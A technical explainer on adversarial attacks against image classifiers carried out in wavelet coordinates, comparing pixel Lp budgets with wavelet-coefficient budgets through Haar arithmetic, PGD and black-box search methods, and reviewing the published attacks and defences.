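# Adversarial attacks in the wavelet domain and defences based on pixel norms

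## What do pixel budgets and wavelet coefficients measure?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely in image classification, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier label a cat as a truck. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection among the systems where these attacks matter.

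The size of an adversarial change is usually measured pixel by pixel, but it can also be measured in wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform rewrites the image as a list of these coefficients, each giving the strength of a small pattern at one place, scale and orientation, and an attacker can choose which of them to change. Pixels and coefficients can describe exactly the same images, but a change that is small by one measure can be large by the other. Most defences rely on the pixel measure.

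### Perturbations and budgets

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, contains images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 3,072 values. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and models usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

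Let y be the correct label of an image x. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a vector δ, called the perturbation, and x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier no longer picks y. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also requires δ to belong to a perturbation set Δ, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. Without this condition, pasting a truck over a cat would count as a successful attack. Researchers normally choose Δ so that no change in it alters the true label.

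A threat model states what Δ is and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error changes when each input value changes slightly. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on one model and tries it on another.

The most common way to define Δ is a limit ε on the size of δ, and there are several ways to measure size. For p of 1 or more, the Lp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is then the sum of absolute changes and L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the largest entry swamps the rest, so L∞ is the largest single change. L0 is the number of entries that change at all (not strictly a norm, though everyone treats it as one).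 The measures can rank the same changes quite differently, as three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image show:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value moves by 2/255 | 3,072 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Neither budget's set of allowed perturbations contains the other. Changing a single value by 0.5 just meets the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L∞ budget, while changing every value by 8/255 just meets the L∞ budget but gives an L2 norm more than three times the limit. On ImageNet, the usual budgets are 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, changes each value by only about 2/255.

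These numbers are conventions that Croce and colleagues took from the existing literature, on the understanding that no change within them should alter the true label. They also call robustness to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, since many changes that a person would ignore, such as a slight rotation or colour shift, are very large when measured pixel by pixel.

### Attacking and training inside a budget

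Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a low score. The attacker wants the δ in Δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It repeats one update:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + γ · n(gₖ) ), where gₖ = ∇L(θ, x + δₖ, y)

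Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, γ is the step size, n rescales the gradient, and Π moves the result to the nearest point of Δ. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how n depends on the norm. For an L∞ budget, n keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by γ, and Π clips each entry to the range −ε to ε. For an L2 budget, n divides the gradient by its length, and Π scales the perturbation down to length ε if it is longer. Finally, the attacker clips x + δ to the range 0 to 1 to keep it a valid image. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε using the sign rule.

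Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training of the model. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the defender runs PGD on each image in a training batch and updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals. If the inner maximum were small enough for every image, no perturbation in Δ could fool the model.

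PGD is not guaranteed to find that maximum, because the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly equal loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better than PGD. The results are good evidence for this, but not proof, and they apply only to the chosen Δ. Training never included perturbations outside that set. Their experiments used L∞ balls, and they named richer notions of visual similarity as a direction for future work.

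Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly for every perturbation in Δ. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks: two self-tuning forms of PGD, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard by Croce and colleagues, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets.

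With the stronger test, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, down from the reported 47.04%. In 13 of 49 cases, robust accuracy fell more than ten percentage points below the published figure. Defences have improved since then, and the model that led their CIFAR-10 table in 2020, with 59.53%, is now 36th on RobustBench. Most of that progress has been in L∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ but only 20 at 0.5 in L2, along with 30 for ImageNet at 4/255 in L∞.

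### One block of a wavelet transform

The two-dimensional discrete wavelet transform (DWT) is an invertible linear map from pixels to coefficients. Its simplest version uses the Haar wavelet, which works on separate blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block from one colour channel with 0.8 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row. The transform replaces these four numbers with four others:

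| Coefficient | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| LL: overall brightness | (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 | 1.0 |
| LH: left minus right | (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.2) / 2 | 0.2 |
| HL: top minus bottom | (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 2 | 0.4 |
| HH: one diagonal minus the other | (0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 | 0 |

L stands for a low-pass filter, which adds neighbours, and H for a high-pass filter, which subtracts them. Authors differ over which mixed coefficient is LH and which is HL, so the labels need checking in each paper. LL is the coarse coefficient. The other three are detail coefficients, and they show that this block darkens towards the bottom, darkens more gently towards the right, and has no diagonal structure.

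The four pixels can be recovered exactly from the four coefficients. For example, the top-left pixel is half the sum of the coefficients, (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.8. The sum of squares is also the same for the pixels (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1.2) and the coefficients (1.0 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0 = 1.2). This holds for every block because dividing by 2 makes the transform orthonormal, so it preserves Euclidean length, as a rotation of the coordinate axes does. The L2 norm of a perturbation is therefore the same whether computed from pixels or from orthonormal wavelet coefficients.

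The other measures can change when pixels are converted to coefficients. In this block, the absolute values add up to 2.0 as pixels and 1.6 as coefficients. The largest entry rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the number of non-zero entries falls from four to three. A limit on L0, L1 or L∞ therefore allows a different set of changes depending on whether it is applied to pixels or coefficients.

Because the transform is linear, the coefficients of x + δ are the coefficients of x plus those of δ. *T-MLA* (2025), which presents a wavelet attack on neural image compression, concludes from this that just adding noise to wavelet coefficients is equivalent to adding noise to pixels and wastes the main advantage of the representation. The equivalence is correct as a statement about which images an attacker can reach, since every change to the coefficients is also some change to the pixels. But an attacker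 who may alter only the HH coefficients, or only fifty coefficients in total, has a different perturbation set from one who may alter each pixel by up to 8/255. Papers on wavelet attacks often choose the coordinates and Δ together, although these are separate decisions.

### Subbands, levels and other transforms

The Haar transform produces 256 coefficients of each kind when applied to every block of a 32 by 32 channel. Arranged in their original positions, the coefficients form four 16 by 16 images called subbands. The LL subband looks like a shrunken copy of the picture. LH responds to vertical edges, HL to horizontal edges and HH to diagonal texture.

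Applying the same transform to the LL subband gives four 8 by 8 subbands at level 2, and each further level halves the width and height again. After three levels, the channel's 1,024 values have become nine detail subbands and a 4 by 4 coarse image, which together still contain 1,024 numbers. A Haar coefficient describes a patch of 2 by 2 pixels at level 1, 4 by 4 at level 2, and 8 by 8 at level 3, so higher levels describe coarser patterns. Other wavelets, such as the Daubechies family, use longer filters that overlap between patches, which gives smoother patterns without Haar's hard block edges.

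The Fourier transform also sorts an image by coarseness, but each of its coefficients measures a wave of one precise frequency across the entire picture, so it has no location. Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues (2021) prefer wavelets for this reason in *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations*, since wavelets record both where a pattern lies and how fine it is. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosine waves in a similar way, but engineers usually apply it to separate blocks, 8 by 8 pixels in the ordinary JPEG format, so each coefficient has an approximate location. Wavelets give location at every scale but are less exact about frequency, because each level combines a range of frequencies, the highest about twice the lowest.

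### Why most coefficients are small

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. In a patch of clear sky where all four pixels of a block equal 0.5, the coarse coefficient is 1.0 and the three details are exactly zero. If a sharp vertical edge splits the block, with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the coarse coefficient is still 1.0 but LH is 0.8. Large details appear at edges and in strong texture, and edges cover little of the image. A vertical edge running the full height of a 512 by 512 image passes through 256 of its 65,536 blocks, or 0.4%. Natural images therefore have a few large wavelet coefficients and many near zero, a property called sparsity. Sensor noise and fine grain keep most of the small coefficients from being exactly zero.

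JPEG 2000, an image format from the year 2000, depends on this. The encoder applies a DWT over several levels, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number. Most of the small details become zero, and zeros take very few bits to store. The decoder multiplies by the step size again and inverts the transform. With an orthonormal wavelet the squared error in the pixels would equal the squared error in the coefficients, so discarding the smallest coefficients does the least damage in L2. (The wavelet in the format's lossy mode is only nearly orthonormal, and the rule holds approximately.)

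The detail subbands hold little of an image's energy, but classifiers still use them. *Trans-defense* (2025), a denoising method, is based on the observation that most of the perturbation in attacked images sits in these subbands and comparatively little in LL. It rejects deleting the detail coefficients to remove the perturbation, because the model's predictions also depend on them and accuracy on clean images would suffer.

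### How wavelet attacks began

Early attacks on image classifiers mostly used gradients and kept the perturbation small in an Lp norm, as Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020) recount in *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*. The first attacks that altered wavelet coefficients came from steganography, which hides one message inside another. Watermarking software had long used the discrete wavelet transform (DWT) and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to hide a mark in a picture without visibly damaging it. In 2020 several groups noticed that a hidden picture could also cause a neural network to misclassify the image containing it.

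*Probabilistic Analysis of Targeted Attacks Using Transform-Domain Adversarial Examples* (Yahya, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) used the DWT and the DCT to embed a specially designed watermark in handwritten digits from MNIST. *Steganographic universal adversarial perturbations* (Ud Din, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) used a transform domain to hide a single secret image in any target image. The method needs no knowledge of the target model and no iterative search, and on ImageNet it fooled four popular classifiers at rates of up to 89%.

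Xiang and colleagues objected that Yahya's group had not explained clearly how to produce the special watermark, and that the method would be hard to apply to other data. Their version uses ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures as watermarks. It decomposes the host image to level 3 and the watermark to level 1, adds a multiple of the watermark's coarse coefficients to the host's coarse subband, and subtracts the same multiple from the three detail subbands. The multiples are 0.02 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.01 for blue, in line with the eye's differing sensitivity to the three colours. The program tries watermarks from a random 1% of the collection, embeds each at most twice, and stops when the classifier's prediction changes. The average success rate was 95.47%, at 1.17 seconds per image. This rate is not directly comparable with success rates at 8/255, because the attack limits the change by embedding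 strength rather than by an Lp budget.

In WaveTransform, from the same year, Anshumaan and colleagues perturb chosen subbands directly instead of embedding a picture. Attacks that change only a small share of the coefficients followed in 2021, as did a generator network from Santamaria-Pang and colleagues that leaves the coarse coefficients untouched and rewrites the details. They found it most effective at level 1 and least effective at level 3. They also wrote that they knew of no earlier attack based on such representations, which suggests that the groups had little contact.

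Later work applies the idea beyond classification. *FABLE* (2025) attacks weather-forecasting models through a three-dimensional Haar transform, with time as the third dimension, and sets the size of the change separately for each component. *T-MLA* searches for subband noise that ruins an image only after a neural compressor has processed it. Defenders also use wavelets. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) looks for regions with unusually strong Haar details at several levels, merges the detections into one mask and blurs the area it covers.

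Kouni and colleagues criticise most attacks of this kind for inserting a transform into PGD but still projecting onto an Lp ball of pixels, so that Δ does not depend on the transform. They instead use Gabor frames, which consist of localised waves like wavelets, except that there are more waves than pixels, and define Δ as an ellipsoid that allows larger changes in some patterns than in others. Against ImageNet models from RobustBench, their adversarial examples transferred from one model to another 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack at 4/255. They gave the ellipsoid the same volume as the L∞ ball to make the comparison fair, but in so many dimensions an ellipsoid of that volume contains perturbations that change some pixels by far more than 4/255. The higher rate therefore comes from a different perturbation set as well as a different search method.

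## What happens to the pixels when a wavelet coefficient changes?

Adding c to one wavelet coefficient changes a patch of pixels whose size depends on the coefficient's level. With an orthonormal wavelet, the L2 norm of the pixel change is always |c|, but the L1 and L∞ norms depend on the level. The same change to a coefficient can therefore stay within an L1 or L∞ limit at one level and exceed it at another.

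### Why the L2 norm stays the same

Write the transform as a matrix W, so that the coefficients of a perturbation δ are Wδ. Each row of W is a pattern, and each coefficient measures how strongly δ contains that pattern. In an orthonormal wavelet, all the patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which makes WᵀW the identity matrix. Therefore

‖Wδ‖₂² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖₂²

where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm. The inverse transform is simply Wᵀ, so adding c to one coefficient adds c times its pattern to the image.

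The perturbations with a norm of at most r form a ball of radius r. This equation means the L2 ball contains the same perturbations whether the attacker computes the norm from pixels or from coefficients. So if a proof shows that no perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.5 changes a model's answer, it also covers wavelet perturbations of that size, no matter which coefficients they change or how few.

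### One Haar coefficient at five levels

At level 1, a Haar coefficient is half a sum or difference of four pixels, so its pattern has four entries of +1/2 or −1/2. A level 2 coefficient does the same to four LL coefficients, so its pattern covers 16 pixels with entries of ±1/4. In general, a level j pattern covers 4ʲ pixels with entries of ±1/2ʲ, and adding c to the coefficient moves each of those pixels up or down by c/2ʲ. The norms follow directly:

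- L∞ = c / 2ʲ
- L1 = 4ʲ × c / 2ʲ = 2ʲ × c
- L2 = √(4ʲ × c² / 4ʲ) = c

For c = 0.5 on one channel of 32 by 32 pixels, the values are:

| Level | Pixels changed (L0) | Change per pixel (L∞) | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25, or 64/255 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.125, or 32/255 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.063, or 16/255 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.031, or 8/255 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.016, or 4/255 | 16 | 0.5 |

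All five changes have an L2 norm of exactly 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The usual L∞ limit is 8/255. The level 1 change is about eight times that limit and the level 3 change about twice. The level 4 change is just within it, at 7.97/255 before rounding, and the level 5 change is about half of it. An attacker bound by 8/255 can change a single coefficient by at most 0.063 at level 1 and 1.004 at level 5.

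On ImageNet, where the usual limits are 3 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞, changing a single Haar coefficient cannot reach the L2 limit without exceeding the L∞ limit. To stay within both, the change would have to be spread over a patch 256 pixels wide, but the images are only 224 pixels wide.

Coefficients in the same subband affect separate patches of pixels. Compared with changing one coefficient by c, changing k of them by c each multiplies the L2 norm of the pixel change by √k and leaves the L∞ norm the same. Patches from different subbands can overlap, so their effects on a pixel can add up. For example, changing all four coefficients of one block by c can change one of its pixels by 2c. If every coefficient of a five-level transform can change by up to c, a single pixel can change by up to 2.94c.

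A change of 0.5 is also proportionally larger at finer levels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a detail coefficient at level j lies between −2ʲ⁻¹ and 2ʲ⁻¹, so 0.5 is half the largest possible value at level 1 and one thirty-second of it at level 5. *T-MLA* found that the largest coefficient in real photographs grows by a factor of about 1.9 per level. Its attack sets a separate limit for each subband, loosest at the finest level: 0.097 at level 1, 0.054 at level 2, 0.03 at level 3 and 0.017 for the coarse image. Changing one coefficient by its limit can then move a pixel by about 12/255 at level 1 but only 1/255 at level 3.

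These numbers assume the orthonormal scaling, which some software does not use. If a program averages the four pixels of a block instead of halving their sum, a change of 0.5 to one coefficient moves every pixel in the patch by 0.5, at any level. The appendix of *T-MLA* mixes the two conventions, giving the forward Haar transform with the factor of 1/2 and the inverse without it, so a programmer who copied both would double every pixel value.

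### From pixels back to coefficients

Conversely, changing one pixel in a five-level transform affects 16 of the channel's 1,024 coefficients, because each pixel belongs to three detail patterns at every level and to one coarse pattern. If the pixel moves by 0.5, the three level 1 coefficients each change by 0.25, the three level 2 coefficients by 0.125, and the change keeps halving at each further level. The squares of all 16 changes add up to 0.25, which is the square of the pixel's change.

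Now let every value of a 32 by 32 colour image move by exactly 8/255, some up and some down. The L2 norm is 1.74 whatever the signs are, but the signs decide which coefficients change:

- If all the values rise together, only the coarse coefficient of each channel changes, by 1.004. Three coefficients describe the entire perturbation.
- If the signs alternate like a chessboard, the change is entirely in the level 1 HH subbands, where 768 coefficients move by 0.063 each.
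- If the signs are random, the perturbation reaches every subband, and about two thirds of the 3,072 coefficients are non-zero. (The rest are zero because equal numbers of plus and minus signs happen to cancel.)

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) observe in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that people see L∞ perturbations as random noise. Such perturbations are closest to the random case, and an attacker who can change only a few wavelet coefficients could not reproduce them.

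### How the other balls differ

For two pixels, a and b, the Haar coefficients are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The L∞ ball that limits the change in each pixel to ε is a square. The L∞ ball that limits the change in each coefficient to ε is a square of the same size, turned by 45 degrees. Raising both pixels by ε reaches a corner of the pixel square, but it changes the first coefficient by 1.41ε and so falls outside the coefficient square. Raising only a by 1.41ε reaches a corner of the coefficient square but falls outside the pixel square. The L2 ball is a circle, so it is the same for pixels and coefficients.

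With 1,024 pixels, the squares become 1,024-dimensional cubes that still have equal volume and overlap, but neither contains the other. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023), which trains classifiers on images with altered wavelet coefficients, converts a pixel budget into a coefficient budget using the equality of L2 norms and two unspecified constants. For a five-level Haar transform of one 32 by 32 channel, the largest coefficient change can be up to 32 times the largest pixel change, which happens when the whole channel brightens evenly. The largest pixel change can be up to 2.94 times the largest coefficient change. A conversion that must hold for every perturbation is therefore very loose in one direction.

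The wavelet L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute coefficient changes to some number τ. Its corners are the perturbations that put all of τ on one coefficient, and every other member is a weighted average of corners. An L2 or L∞ ball that contains the corners must therefore contain the whole wavelet L1 ball. Each corner has an L2 norm of τ, so a wavelet L1 ball of radius 0.5 lies inside the pixel L2 ball of radius 0.5. The wavelet L1 ball fits inside the pixel L∞ ball of radius 8/255 only if τ is at most 0.063 when level 1 coefficients can change, or at most 1.004 when only level 5 coefficients can. Limiting only the number of changed coefficients does not keep a perturbation inside any of these balls, because even a single coefficient can change by any amount.

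Faghri and colleagues tested a coefficient budget on leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using Fourier coefficients instead of wavelets. At each step, their attack transforms the gradient, sets the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient to ε without changing its phase, and transforms back. At ε = 20/255, all the models had almost zero accuracy, although Faghri and colleagues describe the perturbations as perceptually small. Under their orthonormal scaling, a perturbation with every coefficient at 20/255 has an L2 norm of 4.35, nearly nine times the usual limit. The result is good evidence that the models' robustness does not extend to this larger and differently shaped set of perturbations, but it is not evidence against their robustness within their own pixel budgets.

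### Wavelets that are not orthonormal

Biorthogonal wavelets use one set of patterns to compute the coefficients and a different set to rebuild the image. Cohen, Daubechies and Feauveau (1992), in *Biorthogonal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets*, showed that exact reconstruction is still possible, and that under fairly general conditions the two sets form a pair of Riesz bases. For a Riesz basis with patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, two positive constants A and B replace the equality of norms. If a is the list of coefficients, then

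A‖a‖₂² ≤ ‖Σ aₙxₙ‖₂² ≤ B‖a‖₂²

The middle term is the squared L2 norm of the image that the coefficients produce. *Randomized Wavelets on Arbitrary Domains and Applications to Functional MRI Analysis* (2013) notes in an appendix that A = B = 1 gives the orthogonal case.

A coefficient change of norm r therefore produces a pixel change with a norm between √A × r and √B × r. If A is 0.8 and B is 1.2, for example, a coefficient change of norm 0.5 produces a pixel change with a norm between about 0.45 and 0.55. To guarantee a pixel norm within 0.5, an attacker would have to keep the coefficient norm below 0.456. The two wavelets in the JPEG 2000 standard, known as 5/3 and 9/7 after their filter lengths, are both biorthogonal. *Mathematical Properties of the JPEG2000 Wavelet Filters* (Unser and Blu, 2003) calculates the bounds for both and finds the 9/7 wavelet very close to orthonormal.

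Frames have more patterns than the image has pixels. For any image x, the frame bounds A and B keep the sum of the squared coefficients between A‖x‖₂² and B‖x‖₂². The extra patterns also make the coefficients depend on one another. For example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane, pointing 120 degrees apart, form a frame with A = B = 1.5, and the three coefficients of any point add up to zero. An attacker cannot raise the first coefficient by 1 and leave the others unchanged, because the changes must also add up to zero. The nearest achievable change is 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

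Kouni and colleagues therefore call a coefficient change admissible only if some pixel perturbation produces it. They prove that a pixel perturbation of size ε changes the coefficients by at most a constant times ε, and that an admissible coefficient change of size ε comes from a pixel perturbation of size at most another constant times ε. In L2, with the tightest frame bounds A and B, these constants are √B and 1/√A. Their Gabor frame has four times as many patterns as the image has pixels, or twice as many along each side.

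### How much each budget can raise the loss

Two perturbation sets of equal volume can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The largest value of gᵀδ over a ball of radius 1 is the dual norm of g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times this dual norm, to first order.

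With a pixel L∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient. Every contribution is positive, so the gain is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g. With an L2 budget, the best perturbation is parallel to g, and the gain is ε times the L2 norm of g. With an L1 budget, the attacker does best by putting the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient.

An orthonormal transform W preserves inner products as well as lengths, so gᵀδ = (Wg)ᵀ(Wδ). The same rules therefore hold in wavelet coordinates, with Wg in place of g. With a wavelet L1 budget of τ, the attacker puts all of it on the coefficient where Wg is largest and gains τ times that entry. The table gives the gains for two gradients on a single Haar block. The first is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the second is 2 at the top-left pixel and zero elsewhere.

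| Budget | First-order gain | Left-right gradient | Single-pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L∞, ε | ε × L1 norm of g | 4ε | 2ε |
| L2 in pixels or coefficients, ε | ε × L2 norm of g | 2ε | 2ε |
| Pixel L1, τ | τ × largest entry of g | τ | 2τ |
| Wavelet L1, τ | τ × largest entry of Wg | 2τ | τ |
| Wavelet L∞, ε | ε × L1 norm of Wg | 2ε | 4ε |

The left-right gradient is a single Haar pattern, so an attacker with a wavelet L1 budget gains twice as much from it as one with a pixel L1 budget of the same size. The advantage reverses for the single-pixel gradient. Neither attacker can gain more than an L2 attacker with the same budget, since no entry of Wg is larger than the L2 norm of g. Restricting an attack to a few coefficients therefore always reduces its first-order gain, unless the gradient has only those coefficients. The reduction is small if a few coefficients account for most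 of the gradient's L2 norm.

On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 gives a gain of 8/255 times the L1 norm of the gradient g, and the usual L2 budget of 0.5 gives a gain of 0.5 times its L2 norm. The L∞ budget gives the larger gain when the L1 norm is more than about 16 times the L2 norm. That ratio is 1 when the gradient is nonzero at a single value and about 55 when it is spread evenly over all 3,072. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the L∞ limit by d^(1/p) to get a comparable Lp limit, where d is the number of values. This rule converts 8/255 to an L2 limit of 1.74, so by their standard the usual L2 budget is much stricter than the L∞ budget.

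The paper also contrasts adversarial perturbations with random noise. If each value moves by ε with a random sign, most contributions cancel and the loss typically changes by about ε times the L2 norm of the loss gradient g. An attacker who chooses the signs can raise the loss by ε times the L1 norm, which is up to 55 times as much. These formulas apply to small perturbations. The curvature of the loss could matter more for larger ones, but the first-order term dominated in the paper's experiments.

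Kouni and colleagues use the ellipsoid of all δ with δᵀMδ ≤ ε², for which the gain is ε√(gᵀM⁻¹g). Their attack steps along M⁻¹g, which gives more weight to the directions where the ellipsoid is widest.

### When wavelet coordinates help the search

Rewriting an L2 attack in an orthonormal wavelet basis does not change its result unless something else about the attack also changes. The L2 version of PGD only rescales vectors by their length, which the wavelet transform W preserves. Running it on the coefficients and transforming back therefore gives the same image at every step, apart from rounding.

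One possible explanation is the step rule, because the effect of a sign step depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the gradient on a block is 0.8 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row. Its Haar coefficients are then 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. The pixel sign step adds 1 to every pixel. The wavelet sign step adds 1 to each of the three non-zero coefficients, which changes the pixels by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. This darkens the last pixel, although brightening it would raise the loss. The first-order gain is 2.0 for the pixel step and 1.6 for the wavelet step, but the wavelet step also has a smaller L2 norm (1.73 against 2). Optimisers such as Adam, which *T-MLA* uses, adjust the step separately for each coordinate, so their path also depends on the choice of coordinates.

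An attacker can deliberately push many of the coefficient changes towards zero by adding a sparsity penalty, λ times the L1 norm of the changes, to the objective. *T-MLA* does this and reports that changing λ in the third decimal place can alter whether the search converges.

Sparsity and smoothness conflict when an attack perturbs pixels directly. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine network architectures on four datasets with pixel Lp budgets for p between 1 and 2. To make the attacks comparable in strength, they chose each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness. Wavelets reduce this conflict because changing a single coarse coefficient, the sparsest possible change in the wavelet domain, alters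 a broad patch of pixels.

However, clipping can make a sparse wavelet perturbation less sparse. If all four pixels in a block are 0.95, adding 0.5 to the LH coefficient should raise the left pixels to 1.2 and lower the right ones to 0.7. Clipping to the valid range limits the left pixels to 1.0, so the LH coefficient changes by only 0.3, and the LL coefficient, which the attacker did not modify, changes by −0.2.

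An attacker can also restrict the search to certain subbands, as Santamaria-Pang and colleagues do by changing only the details of one chosen scale. Every Haar detail pattern has equal numbers of positive and negative entries, so a level 1 Haar attack of this kind leaves the average brightness of every 2 by 2 block unchanged. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) introduces the restricted dual norm to study colour shifts, but it can also measure the gain from such an attack. It is the largest gᵀδ over perturbations δ of size 1 inside a chosen subspace. For an L2 budget and one subband, it equals the L2 norm of the gradient's coefficients in that subband. If the level 1 HH subband holds 10% of the gradient's squared length, an attack confined to it gains √0.1, or about 32%, of what the full L2 attack gains.

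*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) restricts PGD to selected DCT patterns while keeping the usual L∞ limits on pixel changes. Every perturbation this allows was already allowed under the L∞ limits alone, so the restriction cannot make the true worst case worse. However, the narrower search may find bad cases that a finite run of ordinary PGD misses.

Restricting the perturbation can reduce the number of queries a black-box attack needs. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a random pattern from an orthonormal basis and adds ε times that pattern to the image. If the model's confidence in the correct class does not fall, SimBA subtracts the pattern instead, and if that fails too, it moves to another pattern. It never uses a pattern twice, so all the steps are perpendicular and the L2 norm after T steps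 is at most √T × ε. With the paper's step size of 0.2, 225 successful steps give an L2 norm of 3.

They compared single pixel values with low-frequency DCT patterns. On a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 98% of the DCT patterns lowered the model's confidence when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel ones. The median number of queries over 1,000 ImageNet images was 582 with the DCT and 944 with pixels. But the DCT version had a lower final success rate. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, the DCT version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

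The saving probably comes from the restriction to low frequencies, not from the change of basis. For any complete orthonormal basis of n patterns, the squares of the first-order changes add up to ‖g‖₂², so their average is ‖g‖₂²/n whether the patterns are pixels, DCT patterns or wavelets. Guo and colleagues began with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies, and the average rises if that eighth holds more than an eighth of the gradient's squared length. The restriction would also explain the failures, since some images may have no adversarial example among the low frequencies. Guo and colleagues expected SimBA to work with any orthonormal basis whose patterns are easy to sample, which includes Haar, but they tested only pixels and the DCT.

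*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) lists the original ImageNet result for the DCT version as 97.8% success with an average of 1,283 queries and an L2 norm of 3.1. Its own re-run was less favourable, with 86.9% success, about 2,112 queries and a norm of 4.6.

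## How does an attack follow gradients through a wavelet transform?

A gradient attack in wavelet coordinates adjusts coefficients instead of pixels. At each step, the attacker rebuilds the image from its coefficients, runs the classifier on it, and backpropagates through both operations to find how each coefficient affects the loss. *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan et al., 2020) uses this method and lets the attacker choose which subbands to change. Every pixel must still be within 8/255 of its original value, so pixel PGD could in principle find any perturbation that this attack can.

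### The gradient with respect to a coefficient

For an orthonormal wavelet with transform W, the loss as a function of the coefficients c is L(θ, Wᵀc, y), and the chain rule gives

∇L with respect to c = W × (∇L with respect to x)

The attacker computes the ordinary pixel gradient and applies the wavelet transform to it. Suppose the pixel gradient on one Haar block is 3 and −1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The transform gives 1 for LL, 3 for LH, 1 for HL and 1 for HH, so a small increase h in the LH coefficient raises the loss by about 3h. An attacker who can change only LL has to ignore the other three values. Raising LL brightens all four pixels, including the two on the right, where brightening lowers the loss.

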